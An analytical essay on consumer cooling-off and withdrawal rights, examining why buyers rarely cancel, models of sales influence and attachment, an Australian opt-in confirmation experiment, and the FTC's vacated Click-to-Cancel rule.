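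The old sales pitch had probably brought in people who were not sure they wanted the service, and many of them later left, so it is unlikely that customers lost three-quarters of their protection. The right to withdraw had made it easier to sign these people up. In Sovern's survey, 31 percent of responding firms thought the right to cancel made buyers more willing to buy, while 58 percent did not.

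Introduction agencies, which find partners for paying clients, reduced withdrawals after the sale. One agent said about three clients a month changed their minds, but only one in three left after the agency talked to them. The agent insisted it was the client's decision. Some clients may have needed only reassurance or a cheaper package, but the conversation also put clients who were trying to cool off back in touch with the person who had sold to them. Another agent had doubtful clients pay a $1,000 joining fee and sign a request to start work at once, which got around the law, which allowed only a small charge for cancelling.

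The highest figure in the report comes from a company that sold "wealth education" at seminars, charging $3,000 to $6,000 to people who bought on the day. The statutory right did not cover most seminars, but some of the company's forms contained a voluntary money-back guarantee in the small print. The company promoted this guarantee only once, and about 70 percent of buyers asked for a refund that time.

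That 70 percent is one representative's recollection of one event, so it can't be used to estimate how often buyers use withdrawal rights in general. It does show that many buyers can regret a purchase without withdrawing from it when nobody mentions their right to do so. If the company had reported only its usual refunds, its customers would have seemed far more content than they were.

### Returns to shops and websites

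People return ordinary purchases more often than they cancel the contracts covered by Sovern's survey. In a trade survey that Sovern cites, American retailers reported returns worth 8.77 percent of total sales in 2012. A 2008 report put the rate for online shops at around 7 percent. Both figures are old and cover returns made under voluntary policies as well as legal rights. They also include unwanted gifts and some fraud.

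The comparison is still useful because only some customers can try the product before their right to withdraw expires. Someone who orders shoes online can put them on, while someone who orders a new roof has only a drawing and a price during the three-day cancellation period. Clothes suit a withdrawal right particularly well because the buyer can discover a problem within minutes of opening the parcel, and returning them is already a normal part of shopping. A high return rate for clothes would mostly reflect poor fit, and would not show that a withdrawal right protects buyers from sales pressure.

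### Reasons for low use

Buyers rarely use withdrawal rights partly because many don't know about them. In Victoria, a third of people who bought something with a cooling-off period did not know about it at the time. But ignorance can hardly explain why none of the American consumers interviewed in 1981 had cancelled. About 43 percent said without prompting that they had three days to cancel, and another 41 percent said they knew of the right when the interviewer mentioned it, although some of these may only have been agreeing.

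Some buyers know about the right and still can't use it. *Door to Door* (Marks, 2002) examined more than 1,500 reports from Citizens Advice Bureaux, a British network of free advice offices. One client in Kent had bought a vacuum cleaner for £1,650 after a caller told her she had won free carpet cleaning. Nobody gave her notice of her right to cancel, and when she learned of it and wrote to the company, it ignored her letters. Another client, in Hampshire, decided overnight that he could not afford a £685 hearing aid. He had invited the salesman by answering a leaflet, and British law at that time generally gave no right to cancel after an invited visit. Because these reports come from people who sought help, they don't show how common such cases were.

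The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1984 for a simpler explanation, that buyers liked what they had bought. The 1981 consumer survey gives this some support. About 78 percent of buyers were very satisfied and only 8 percent were not satisfied at all. Interviewers asked dissatisfied buyers who had not acted why they hadn't, and 63 percent said they weren't that dissatisfied. But 27 percent said that acting would do no good, and 27 percent said that they did not want to offend the salesperson. These percentages are rough because fewer than thirty people were in this group.

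Satisfaction alone cannot explain why buyers in Victoria did not cancel, because many had regrets. About 24 percent of buyers there had second thoughts about a purchase at some point. The share was 37 percent for doorstep sales and 49 percent for telephone sales. The agency did not find that all of these people had been deceived or pressured, and some products were just disappointing.

McChesney's argument gives too little weight to timing. In the American survey, 82 percent of buyers received their goods after the three-day cancellation period had ended, and only seven people said they were unhappy before the goods arrived. Buyers may have been satisfied during that period mainly because they had not yet seen what they had bought. Complaints made before the FTC's rule fit this pattern. The Michigan Consumer Council received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in one year, and only seven involved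 buyers who had asked the seller to cancel within three business days.

Longer windows help with this only up to a point. A couple in Victoria bought an $8,000 education package after a salesman told them that their children were behind at school. The children lost interest after the ten-day window had closed. The mother said she would have felt uncomfortable returning the package earlier because she had not really tried it. Another mother had doubts about a similar $6,000 package well before the deadline and argued with her husband about it for days. They kept it, largely because they were embarrassed and afraid of how the company would respond. When dissatisfied buyers in Victoria explained why they had not withdrawn, the most common reason was that the window had closed (23 percent), followed by not having thought of it (16 percent).

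### Could an unused right still deter bad sellers?

The remaining explanation is that the rules deterred sellers from pressuring customers, as Senator Moss had predicted, so few customers had a reason to cancel. McChesney acknowledged that low use was compatible with this, but thought it equally possible that sales pressure had never been much of a problem.

Low cancellation rates cannot settle whether cooling-off rules deter dishonest sellers. Sovern finds deterrence implausible because dishonest sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens, but a rule that had driven out every dishonest seller would also produce very few cancellations. Settling the question requires separate evidence about how sellers behave.

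The evidence is thin. Of the executives Walker Research interviewed in 1981, 17 percent said the rule benefited the industry by reducing high-pressure selling, but only 4 percent named this as a benefit at their own company. In the consumer survey, 77 percent of people who bought by telephone were very satisfied in states with a cooling-off law for telephone sales, compared with 70 percent in states without one. However, the samples were small, and people in states without such a law were slightly more likely to think they had a cooling-off right. The right did not end hard selling in Victoria, where people did use it. A salesman there still spent up to four hours in a family's home demonstrating an education package.

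The economists Rekaiti and Van den Bergh explain why occasional cancellations might not change a seller's behaviour. Some buyers, whom they call marginal, compare offers after signing and cancel if they find a better one. The others keep what they bought, regardless of the forms the seller gives them. If most customers are in the second group, the seller may do best by refunding the few who complain and continuing to sell poor products to everyone else.

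A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose each sale that a firm makes through pressure earns £200 if the buyer keeps the product, and costs £50 in wasted time and transport if the buyer cancels. If *u* is the share of pressured buyers who cancel, pressure remains profitable as long as

(1 − *u*) × 200 > *u* × 50, which means *u* < 80 percent.

The amounts are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. Even if a cancellation cost the firm as much as a successful sale earned, pressure would remain profitable until half of the pressured buyers cancelled. A firm that refunds one customer in twenty loses very little.

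But *u* is a share of pressured buyers only. If one sale in fifty involved pressure and 80 percent of those buyers cancelled, the right would be working very well even though only 1.6 percent of all contracts ended early. None of the American surveys measured the share of pressured buyers who cancelled, which would show whether the rule deters anyone.

The Victorian survey allows a very rough estimate of the share of buyers with second thoughts who withdrew. About 35 percent of adults had made a covered purchase without withdrawing from one. If 24 percent of them had second thoughts, that is about 8 percent of adults, the same as the share who withdrew. This assumes that the people who reported second thoughts had kept their purchases, as the follow-up question about why they hadn't cancelled implies. About half of the people with doubts then used the right, and the share would be higher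 among those whose doubts came in time. This is far higher than the American figures suggest, though it may still be too low to make pressure selling unprofitable.

### When "largely unused" is accurate

Surveys of buyers and sellers agree that buyers cancel only a small share of contracts under the three-day American right, although the surveys are old and the most recent one covers mainly building contractors. The same was not true of Victorian households buying energy and telephone services, who had longer to decide and could leave at almost no cost. The low American rate is also weak evidence about trades in which customers have weeks to think before they sign.

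Use rates don't measure all of the value of a withdrawal right. A man in Victoria, whom the agency calls Zack, bought an alarm system from a door-to-door salesperson and then found that it needed an extra $150 power point. The salesperson did not return his calls. Zack faxed the company that he would withdraw unless it paid for the power point, and it paid. He got what he wanted because he could cancel, but he would be counted as not having used the right.

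Sellers can also benefit from a right that people do not use. When First Alliance, an American mortgage lender, was sued over one of its loans, it pointed out in the press that the borrower could have backed out during two separate three-day periods. Its founder said that "she decided not to". The company behind the mood service could defend itself in much the same way if only 1 percent of its users stopped within fourteen days. But such a low rate could mean that users were happy with the service, had already become attached to it, or had forgotten about the deadline.

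## What happens to a buyer's judgement during the window

Telling satisfied users from attached or forgetful ones requires knowing what happened to each user's judgement between signing up and the deadline.

A withdrawal right relies on the buyer learning about the product during the window and on sales influence fading. Sales influence is the temporary rise in a buyer's valuation caused by the sales encounter. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh were referring to this fading when they wrote that the buyer's preferences must return to normal before the window closes. But having and using a product can also make people value it more, and this attachment may grow while the sales influence shrinks.

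### Which influences fade

In *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), the legal scholar Eidenmüller separates external causes of distorted judgement from those in the buyer's own mind. External causes include surprise, time pressure and having no easy way to end the conversation, and their effects normally fade once the buyer is away from the seller. Eidenmüller thinks the right to withdraw should be compulsory for doorstep sales, because a seller who can pressure someone into buying a vacuum cleaner could also pressure them into signing away the right to return it.

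A buyer's own biases may not fade at all during the window. People tend to be too optimistic, to give too much weight to the present and to prefer what they already have. They also struggle with complicated contracts, which seems to be one reason European law lets them withdraw from timeshares, loans and life insurance. Eidenmüller doubts a window helps with this, since a loan agreement is as hard to understand after signing as before. If anything, people should think hardest just before they commit. Eidenmüller still accepts the right for these contracts because a mistake can be very costly, salespeople often apply pressure too, and buyers can use the time to get advice. So when a contract is confusing, the window mostly helps buyers who seek advice.

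Money worries, such as an unpaid electricity bill, can also continue after the salesman leaves. In *Australian Consumer Law Review* (2016), the advocacy group Consumer Action Law Centre cites laboratory research from 2013 in which prompting poor people to think about their finances impaired their reasoning about as much as losing a night's sleep.

A window that helps only buyers who make mistakes may still be worth having if it helps them a lot and places little burden on the others. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, argue for this kind of rule, which they call "asymmetric paternalism". Eidenmüller worries more about the burden. Sellers pass on the expense of withdrawals to all their customers, and in one study Eidenmüller cites, 10 percent of customers accounted for 40 percent of withdrawals. People who can undo every purchase also have less reason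 to think before they sign.

### Learning what the product is worth

How much a buyer can learn during the window depends on the product. Economists call loose fruit in a shop a search good, because the customer can judge it by looking. A restaurant dinner is an experience good, which the customer has to try. Legal advice is a credence good, whose quality most clients cannot judge even after receiving it. Eidenmüller points out that a withdrawal right does little for buyers of credence goods, since the window closes before they know whether the purchase was a mistake. It is most useful for experience goods, and selling online creates more of these, because a shopper who could try on a coat in a shop has to order it first online.

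Matthews and Persico (2007), in *Information Acquisition and Refunds for Returns*, note that a buyer can often learn a product's long-run value quickly by having it for a trial period. They study products that suit some people better than others, where buyers do not know in advance how well a product will suit them.

A right to withdraw lets buyers learn about goods by trying them, but it exposes sellers to the loss of value that use causes. Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) model this trade-off in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* and conclude that the right has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule that buyer and seller can agree to drop. They also note that American merchants often promise to take goods back although the law, with narrow exceptions, does not require it.

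A merchant might allow returns because some buyers would not order without them. Suppose a coat costs £100 online, and a buyer thinks it is equally likely to suit them and be worth £130 to them, or not to suit them and be worth only £60. The average is £95, so the buyer would not order the coat if they couldn't return it. If returning it costs £10 in postage and trouble, the buyer has an even chance of gaining £30 or losing £10, so they order it.

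Suppose the coat cost the seller £60. The seller makes £40 if the buyer keeps it and loses £15 if the buyer returns it and it has to be sold at a discount. On average the seller gains £12.50, so both sides do better with the right to return than without it. If the item were an evening dress that lost £50 of its value once worn to a party, the seller would lose £5 on average and would rather not offer returns. Eidenmüller reports that retailers complain of customers who "borrow" evening wear and wedding dresses for a single occasion.

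The best length for a window also depends on this trade-off. A buyer finds out within minutes whether a coat fits, so another month would teach them very little and add wear to the coat. A mattress buyer may need several weeks to judge the mattress.

Eidenmüller objects that Ben-Shahar and Posner consider only the buyer's uncertainty about what a good is worth to them, and so overlook other reasons for a withdrawal right. Eidenmüller argues that the compulsory right for doorstep sales has nothing to do with missing information. The objection seems right, and it can be taken further, because a trial can change whether a coat suits the buyer, by making them attached to it, as well as reveal whether it suited them all along.

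The prospect of returns can also make a seller's advice more believable. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* describes a seller who profits from every sale, whether or not the product is useful to the buyer. A wary buyer has no reason to trust that seller's recommendation. Generous cancellation terms make the advice somewhat more credible, because they make it expensive to recommend the product to people it doesn't suit. But this works only if disappointed buyers cancel. A seller whose customers reliably become attached to the product within a week could offer the same terms at very little cost, so a buyer would learn much less from the offer.

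### A simple model of the decision

A small model helps to show how fading, attachment and the trouble of leaving combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. The buyer withdraws on day *t* if

*v* + *s* · exp(−*t*/*τ*) + *a*(*t*) + *h* < *p*

The letters have these meanings:

- *v* is the product's settled value to the buyer, without sales influence or attachment.
- *s* is the sales influence at the moment of signing.
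- *τ* is its fading time in days. After *τ* days about 37 percent of the influence is left.
- *a*(*t*) is the attachment that has built up by day *t*.
- *h* is exit friction, the time, effort, cost and unpleasantness of leaving, expressed in money.
- *p* is the refund.

Exit friction is on the left because it is a reason to keep the product. A buyer who would pay £10 to avoid the effort of getting a £100 refund will keep any product that seems worth more than £90.

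Suppose a salesman sells someone a £100 set of pans. Their settled value to the buyer is £70, but the sales pitch adds £60, so at the moment of signing they seem worth £130. The influence has a fading time of three days, exit friction is £10 and there is no attachment. The buyer withdraws once

70 + 60 · exp(−*t*/3) + 10 < 100, which means exp(−*t*/3) < 1/3, or *t* > 3 × ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days.

A three-day window closes just before this buyer would withdraw, leaving them with pans worth £30 less to them than they paid. If withdrawing took no effort, the buyer would do it after about 2.1 days, within the window. A seller can therefore honour a short window and still keep buyers like this one from withdrawing in time, by making cancelling a little more awkward.

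Other assumptions change the result further:

| Attachment | Exit friction | Fading time | When withdrawing is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 days | After about 2.1 days |
| None | £10 | 3 days | After about 3.3 days |
| None | £10 | 6 days | After about 6.6 days |
| £3 a day | None | 3 days | Between about day 3.3 and day 9 |
| £5 a day | None | 3 days | Never |

In the last case the buyer never withdraws, even though it would cost nothing. They come closest on about the fourth day, when the pans seem worth about £106 to them. After that, their attachment grows faster than the sales influence fades, so a longer window makes no difference.

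In the £3 a day case, a fourteen-day window is long enough to include the days on which the buyer would want to withdraw, but a buyer who puts off the decision until the deadline will by then want to keep the pans. More time helps this buyer only if they decide early in the window.

Attachment cannot keep growing by the same amount every day. If it grew by £5 a day and stopped at £20, the buyer would want to withdraw after about 5.4 days. If it stopped at £30 or more, they never would. So whether the buyer wants to withdraw depends on how large the attachment eventually becomes as well as how fast it grows at first.

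The model also assumes that the buyer knows the settled value and withdraws as soon as doing so is worthwhile. Real buyers have to learn that value by trying the pans, which may turn out to be worth £40 or £120. They may also never think about withdrawing, which was true of some dissatisfied buyers in Victoria.

### Is attachment a mistake?

The buyer whose growing attachment makes the pans worth £5 more to them each day ends up valuing them at more than £100. It is not obvious that this buyer needs protecting.

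Economists call one form of attachment the endowment effect, which means that people tend to ask more for giving up a thing than they would have paid to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published experimental tests of it in 1990. Eidenmüller lists it among the possible reasons buyers keep bad purchases, but argues that lawmakers who care about efficiency should disregard it. Suppose a buyer would have paid only £70 for the pans but now would not part with them for less than £100. Either figure could serve as the pans' value, and choosing one would be arbitrary.

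Eidenmüller takes cognitive dissonance more seriously. This is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I am careful with money" and "I paid £100 for bad pans". A buyer can relieve it by noticing what is good about the pans and ignoring the rest. They may then keep a plainly bad purchase because they have avoided finding out that it is bad. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, similarly writes that people find it mentally taxing to admit a mistake and avoid having to, often through apathy.

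The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because a buyer who has come to like the pans and one who has talked themselves into liking them will both keep them and tell an interviewer that they are satisfied. A better test might be whether the buyer would still want the pans after looking honestly at their faults, though a withdrawal right does not make anyone do this.

Withdrawal rates are some indirect evidence of how strong attachment is. Eidenmüller puts the rate at 2 to 5 percent for doorstep sales and 15 to 35 percent for distance sales. In Germany, the rate for distance sales rose from 24.2 percent in 1998 to 35.0 percent in 2004. In a 2010 survey of 385 German retailers, the rate ranged from 12.8 percent for gifts to 28.5 percent for shoes and clothing.

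Online buyers return things several times as often as doorstep buyers, even though they usually have the product during the window. For everyday goods, discovering a problem, such as a shoe that pinches, apparently outweighs any attachment buyers form in that time. The comparison is rough because many people order online expecting to send something back. Eidenmüller suspects that a good number of these purchases are try-outs.

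Attachment through use also doesn't explain the very low American rates well, because most buyers in the 1981 survey did not yet have their goods when the window closed. They may have felt committed to their decision or simply done nothing.

### Making a commitment last

Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a withdrawal right gives sellers a perverse reason to strengthen the buyer's commitment enough to outlast the window. Without this right, the buyer's enthusiasm only has to last until they sign.

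People like to act consistently with what they have already done, and salespeople can use this. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that some sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill out the sales agreement themselves. A customer who has written their own order may find it harder to see the purchase as something a salesman did to them.

The "foot in the door" technique works on the same principle. WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report from an Australian community legal centre, explains that the seller begins with requests too small to refuse, such as a few moments of the customer's time. Each request makes the next more awkward to refuse. In one experiment that Hoeppner describes, the effect depended heavily on whether people had carried out the first small request, which was to answer some questions. Among those who had only agreed to answer them,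 33.3 percent complied with a later, larger request, which was not a statistically significant increase. Doing something seems to commit people more than agreeing to do it, which is one reason to expect a buyer who has started using a product to be more committed to it.

Sellers can also exploit the wish to return a favour. A salesman who asks for a large order, accepts a refusal and then proposes a small order appears to have made a concession, and the customer may feel they owe one in return. The small order also looks smaller next to the large one.

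Hoeppner argues that these psychological effects and the trouble of withdrawing reinforce each other. For example, someone who would have to write a letter and pack a parcel has an extra reason to decide the pans are not so bad. In the simple model, this seller tries to lengthen the fading time instead of increasing the initial influence. With £10 of exit friction, a fading time of thirteen days would let the influence outlast a fourteen-day window.

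Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign doorstep contracts and too few will withdraw. The argument rests on general psychology and the burden of withdrawing, so it is better evidence of sellers' incentives than of their behaviour. Some evidence supports the claim about signing. Harrison told The New Daily, in *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), that salespeople are trained to use the cooling-off period, since the important thing is to get a signature on the night. In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling off doesn’t work*, the group's chief executive, Gerard Brody, calls the right "false reassurance" when salespeople know that hardly anyone will use it. Both Harrison and Brody were campaigning to replace the cooling-off right.

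The Victorian telecommunications company that used to reassure hesitant customers fits only half of the prediction, because many who signed did not feel committed and later withdrew.

Hoeppner's remedy is for the law to presume withdrawal instead of consent when the buyer does nothing. German law already treats children's contracts similarly, since they generally need a parent's approval to be valid. For a doorstep sale, the buyer would have to approve the contract later, as a parent does for a child's contract.

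### The Deakin experiment

Opt-in confirmation is a design in which a contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it after a delay. In 2016 Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia compared it with a cooling-off period in an online experiment commissioned by Consumer Action Law Centre.

They offered 759 people a choice between $2 at once and $1 at once plus a chance to win $25. The 240 people who chose the gamble went at random into four groups of 60:

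- The control group received the gamble automatically.
- The cooling-off group had 48 hours to switch to the $2.
- A group whom the provider contacted received an email within 48 hours asking them to confirm the gamble. Anyone who did not confirm got the $2.
- A group who had to contact the provider also got the $2 unless they confirmed by email within 48 hours, but nobody prompted them.

Nobody in the cooling-off group switched, so all 60 kept the gamble. In the group that had to make contact unprompted, apparently nobody confirmed, so all 60 ended up with the $2. People who had made the same choice got opposite results, depending on what happened if they did nothing.

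The result for the prompted group is harder to interpret. Consumer Action Law Centre reports that 70 percent "did not change from their initial choice". Its research brief, *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), takes this to mean that the other 30 percent switched to the $2 when asked, and suggests they thought it was the better option. But people who ignored the email also got the $2, so some of the 30 percent may just not have replied.

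The figures could even mean the reverse, that 30 percent of the prompted group confirmed the gamble and 70 percent ignored the email. The centre says that the unprompted group "did not change" their decision, although none of them confirmed it, so there the phrase must mean that they did nothing. It may mean the same for the prompted group. Harrison writes that around 30 percent "only responded when contacted by the seller", which fits this reading at least as well as the first. On either reading, the experiment cannot show that 30 percent of buyers secretly wanted to cancel.

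It also cannot show which choice was better for the participants. They gave up $1 for a chance to win $25, which is worth more than $1 if the chance is above 4 percent, but the published accounts do not give the odds. Perhaps nobody in the cooling-off group switched because nobody regretted the gamble. If none of 60 people switches, the true switching rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, by the same calculation as for the 1981 survey. That upper limit is no lower than Eidenmüller's range for doorstep sales.

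The experiment involved stakes of a dollar or two, no salesman, and nothing that people could use and become attached to. It is therefore mainly evidence of inertia, the tendency to leave things as they are. It is good evidence of that, and inertia matters a great deal for a right that people must act to use. But someone who would not send an email to swap one small reward for another might well send one to recover $6,000.

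### Confirming a purchase after a delay

Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home should take effect only if the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The company would not be allowed to contact the buyer in the meantime. As with a withdrawal right, the buyer would decide after the salesman had left, but if the buyer forgot to act, the contract would lapse instead of standing.

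In the pans example, the sales influence has fallen from £60 to about £31 by day two, so the pans seem worth about £101 to the buyer. If confirming takes £10 worth of effort, the buyer does not bother and the contract lapses. Two days of delay protect this buyer, whereas a three-day withdrawal window did not, because the effort that discouraged cancelling now discourages confirming.

Some good purchases would lapse too. Someone who valued the pans at £105 without any sales pitch would gain only £5 from buying them, so would not go to £10 worth of effort to confirm. WEstjustice acknowledges the criticism that opt-in confirmation may be "too effective" in this way, but wants a trial, perhaps with solar panels, before anyone rejects the idea. It notes that opponents of the original cooling-off laws also predicted disaster for business, and that little of what they predicted happened.

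Anne Whitehouse, who represented face-to-face sales companies, told The New Daily that confirmation would be one more barrier for consumers and would weaken a sales channel that keeps prices down. She said complaints about door-to-door sales were rare, at "0.0004 per cent, about four in 10,000". These figures differ by a factor of a hundred. Complaints are also a poor measure of regret, since many unhappy buyers never complain. Her point about barriers is stronger, because if all 60 people in the unprompted Deakin group really failed to send one email, a confirmation rule could stop many sales that buyers wanted.

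Eidenmüller suggested a confirmation rule in earlier work but later rejected it. Most buyers would confirm, so the rule would add paperwork to many contracts to end a few. It would also reward people who order something for temporary use and then let the contract lapse. Sellers could largely prevent this by delivering only after confirmation. How serious the paperwork problem is depends on how many contracts are bad, which low withdrawal rates don't show.

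Australia already requires a delay in one trade. From January 2016, vocational colleges could not accept a student's request for a government loan until two business days after enrolment. The rule followed a scandal in which colleges signed up unsuitable students at great public expense. For doorstep sales in general, a 2017 government review kept the cooling-off period for the time being and called for more research. In *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, has since favoured an opt-in approach for unsolicited sales.

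With a reminder, fewer good purchases would lapse. In the Deakin experiment, only people in the prompted group actively confirmed. But if the reminder comes from the salesman, it brings back the influence that the delay was meant to remove. A plain automatic message with equally prominent buttons to confirm and decline might avoid most of that influence.

The timing of delivery is harder to get right. A buyer who confirms before delivery, as under Australia's ban on early supply, has learned nothing from using the product, while one who confirms after two weeks of use may already be attached to it. This hardly matters for a coat, but it matters much more for something like the mood service, where the buyer finds out what the product does for them and gets used to it over the same evenings.

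## How the rule that leaving must be as easy as joining works

After the withdrawal window closes, subscribers who want to leave depend on easy-cancellation rules. The most detailed American rule is the FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), better known as the "Click-to-Cancel" Rule.

A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025, six days before sellers had to comply with its cancellation terms. The rule is still useful because the FTC, in writing it, had to work out what it means for leaving to be as easy as joining. The federal law that now governs online subscriptions leaves that question open.

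### Who and what the 2024 rule covered

The rule applied to every kind of negative option, sold in any medium. The most familiar are automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. The rule also covered "continuity plans", such as water deliveries that continue until the customer stops them, and "prenotification plans", such as book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines. The FTC estimated that 106,000 businesses used negative options. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's article *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* (2026), the commission took the rule to cover sales between businesses too.

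Cancelling under this rule would have achieved less than withdrawing does, because it would only have stopped future charges, and not always all of them. Suppose someone takes out a one-year software licence, pays monthly and agrees to automatic renewal. If they cancelled after four payments, the licence would not renew, but they would still owe the other eight payments.

Much of the rule was about signing up. Sellers could not misrepresent any material fact, meaning one likely to affect the customer's choice, even if it had nothing to do with the subscription terms. They had to disclose all material terms before taking card details. Some of these had to appear right beside the place where the customer agreed: the amount and frequency of the charges, the deadline for stopping them, and how to find the cancellation method. The customer then had to agree to the negative option separately from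 the rest of the purchase, for example by ticking a box that covered nothing else. Sellers had to keep proof of this consent for three years, unless their system made it impossible to buy without consenting.

### Cancelling online, by telephone and in person

A seller had to offer customers a simple way to cancel that stopped the charges immediately. The cancellation method had to be at least as easy to use as the one the customer had used to consent, and it had to work in the same medium.

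| How the customer signed up | How the seller had to let them cancel |
|---|---|
| Online, including by app, text or email | Online, by a method that is easy to find at the time, and without talking to a person or chatbot unless the customer did so to sign up |
| By telephone | By calling a number that someone answers, or that records messages, during normal business hours, at no higher cost than the sign-up call |
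| In person | In person where practical, and also either online or by telephone |

The FTC first proposed that online customers should be able to cancel on the same website or app where they joined. Trade groups pointed out that people don't always look there. Someone who subscribes inside a video game, for instance, may not expect to cancel inside it. The final text therefore required only that the cancellation method be easy to find. A clearly labelled button in the account settings would comply, unless the seller had made those settings hard to find.

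The ban on compulsory conversations responded to one of the most common complaints. One person told the commission they had lost at least thirty hours of their life to "retention specialists". Under the rule, the company could have made a user of the mood service discuss leaving with the chatbot only if the user had signed up by talking to it, rather than by clicking a button, and only if the process stayed simple.

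Telephone sellers had some leeway in how they took cancellations. A one-person business could use an answering machine if it acted promptly on the messages, but no business could take cancellation calls only between midnight and 3 a.m.

For customers who joined in person, the FTC required more than making it as easy to cancel as to join. A gym member who signed up at the front desk may find it much harder to go back there after moving to another city or having a baby. One commenter had gone back three times to cancel because the manager was never there. The gyms' trade association wanted to keep cancellation in person so that staff could check people's identity, but the FTC insisted on a telephone or online alternative.

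### Offers to customers who are trying to leave

A "save" is a seller's attempt to keep a customer who is cancelling, such as an offer of three months at half price. In 2023 the FTC proposed requiring sellers to cancel at once unless the customer clearly agreed to hear a save first, but it dropped this requirement from the final rule.

The FTC had plenty of evidence that sellers used saves as obstacles. But businesses objected that the limit could stop them from warning customers about losing data or offering a welcome discount. They also pointed out that asking permission to make an offer adds another step. The commission concluded that its draft had not struck the right balance and that it needed further comments to revise it. Even without the limit, saves that interfered with simple cancellation would have broken the rule. A single discount offer beside a working cancel button would probably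 have been lawful, but a series of five screens probably would not have been.

The commission also dropped a proposal to require annual reminders for subscriptions without physical deliveries. Without a regular parcel to remind them, people may forget they are paying for a service such as data monitoring. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter regretted the omission. She wrote that many Americans had discovered that they or their parents had paid for years for something nobody used, such as dial-up internet from the 1990s. Easier cancellation would not have helped these people, because they did not know they had anything to cancel.

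### Accidental cancellations, and the cost of compliance

Some trade groups complained that "as easy as" was vague and subjective. The FTC replied that joining and leaving should be similar in time, burden, expense and ease of use, but need not match exactly.

The more practical worry was that people would cancel by mistake. The National Retail Federation cited data suggesting that one-click cancellation often causes this. Alarm companies had perhaps the best case, since a customer who meant to unsubscribe from marketing emails might end their home monitoring, or an intruder might end it for them. Cable companies argued that many customers who ask to cancel really want a cheaper package, and that a conversation serves them better.

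The FTC answered that the rule did not require cancellation to take a single click. A seller could ask customers to confirm that they wanted to cancel, and could check their identity online with the same two-step login that banks use. But the commission refused to approve any checks in advance, because some sellers had used identity checks to delay people.

For most subscriptions this answer seems good enough. A second button, which the EU's withdrawal function also has, should prevent most accidental cancellations. Someone who cancels a streaming service by mistake will find out the next time they want to watch something, and can rejoin. Someone who stays subscribed by mistake may not notice for years. But the owner of an alarm may discover a mistaken cancellation only after a burglary, so it makes sense for an alarm company to confirm the request through a second channel.

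The dispute about cost did more damage to the rule. Early on, the FTC said that compliance would add little burden because most sellers already had disclosures and ways to cancel. An administrative law judge who held hearings on the costs for the FTC disagreed, reasoning that if nearly everyone already complied, the abuses could not be as widespread as the FTC described. The cable industry's trade association estimated that each major operator would have to spend $12 million to $25 million.

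The judge also did a rough calculation, which the court later repeated. With 106,000 businesses affected, the total would exceed $100 million unless each of them needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest likely rate. That implies a rate of about $41 an hour:

106,000 businesses × 23 hours × $41 ≈ $100 million.

The judge thought so few hours were clearly unrealistic for a firm that had to change its forms and sign-up process. In the commission's final analysis, the lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times the highest estimate of the costs. Exceeding $100 million had legal consequences, even though a rule that costs more than that can still be worth having.

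### Why the court struck it down

When the FTC amends a rule and expects the change to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it has to publish a preliminary analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives for public comment before it decides. The commission had first estimated a smaller effect and skipped this step. After the judge's finding, it still did not publish a preliminary analysis, and issued only a final one with the rule.

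On 8 July 2025, the Eighth Circuit vacated the whole rule in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The three-judge panel held that the commission should have gone back and done the preliminary analysis. The FTC argued that the omission had made no difference, but the court disagreed because businesses had lost a chance to argue for less burdensome alternatives and the commission had split three to two.

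The judges did not decide whether the FTC has the power to require easy cancellation across the economy, and they expressly declined to endorse unfair subscription practices. The change of government alone does not explain the outcome. Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) notes that both Republican commissioners had voted against the rule, but the commission defended it in court after Republicans took control.

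The decision restored the FTC's original 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans, so the rule applies to a book-of-the-month club but not to a streaming service.

The FTC restarted the rulemaking process on 11 March 2026 with a notice that contains no draft text. According to Friedman (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on such rules, the FTC asks in the notice whether a new rule is necessary. Kelley Drye reports that the commission also asks whether it is unfair to make save offers instead of promptly cancelling, and requests figures on how long cancelling takes. According to the notice, there were more than 90 complaints a day in 2025, up from at least 33 a day in late 2020. Some of that increase may reflect the growth of subscriptions.

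The comment period closed on 13 April after about a hundred submissions, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). The commission's agenda listed a staff review of them in July, but the commission had announced no replacement by 2 October, when the technology news site TechSpot published *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). The previous attempt took about five years from first notice to final rule.

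### What binds American sellers now

The main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which applies to negative options sold online. The seller must disclose the material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. Jones Day notes that the Act does not define a simple mechanism. The Act also does not require leaving to be as easy as joining, so a seller could argue that a ten-minute phone call is simple enough even if signing up took ten seconds.

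The FTC can also act under its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. It did so against NextMed, a telehealth company, in a complaint that Jones Day describes as essentially applying the vacated rule. But when using this power, the commission has to prove unfairness or deception in each case, whereas under a specific rule it would only have to prove that the company broke the rule.

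About thirty states have their own laws on automatic renewal, and some are stricter than the FTC's 2024 rule. California requires the annual reminder that the FTC dropped, and it also regulates how companies try to keep customers who are canceling.

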